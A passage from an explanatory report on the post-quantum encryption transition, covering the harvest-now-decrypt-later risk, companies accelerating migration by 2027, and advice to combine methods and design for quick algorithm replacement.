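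Waiting to replace encryption carries an additional risk because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. If a hospital takes three years to replace its encryption and its records must stay secret for ten, a break at any time in the next thirteen years could expose some of them. The theft would come before the technical stage that makes it harmful, and nobody may notice it for years. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and that eight technology companies, including both of them, publicly supported the government's call for a faster transition.

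Moving quickly also means relying on newer methods, including the two lattice standards that Anthropic's models had just attacked in theory. CIRG recommended continuing the transition anyway, because the older systems would fall to far smaller quantum computers. It also encouraged organizations to combine methods with different mathematical foundations and to build systems that let them replace any one method quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) described this ability to switch as the real measure of readiness. Being able to switch helps a defender who doesn't know which method will fail first.
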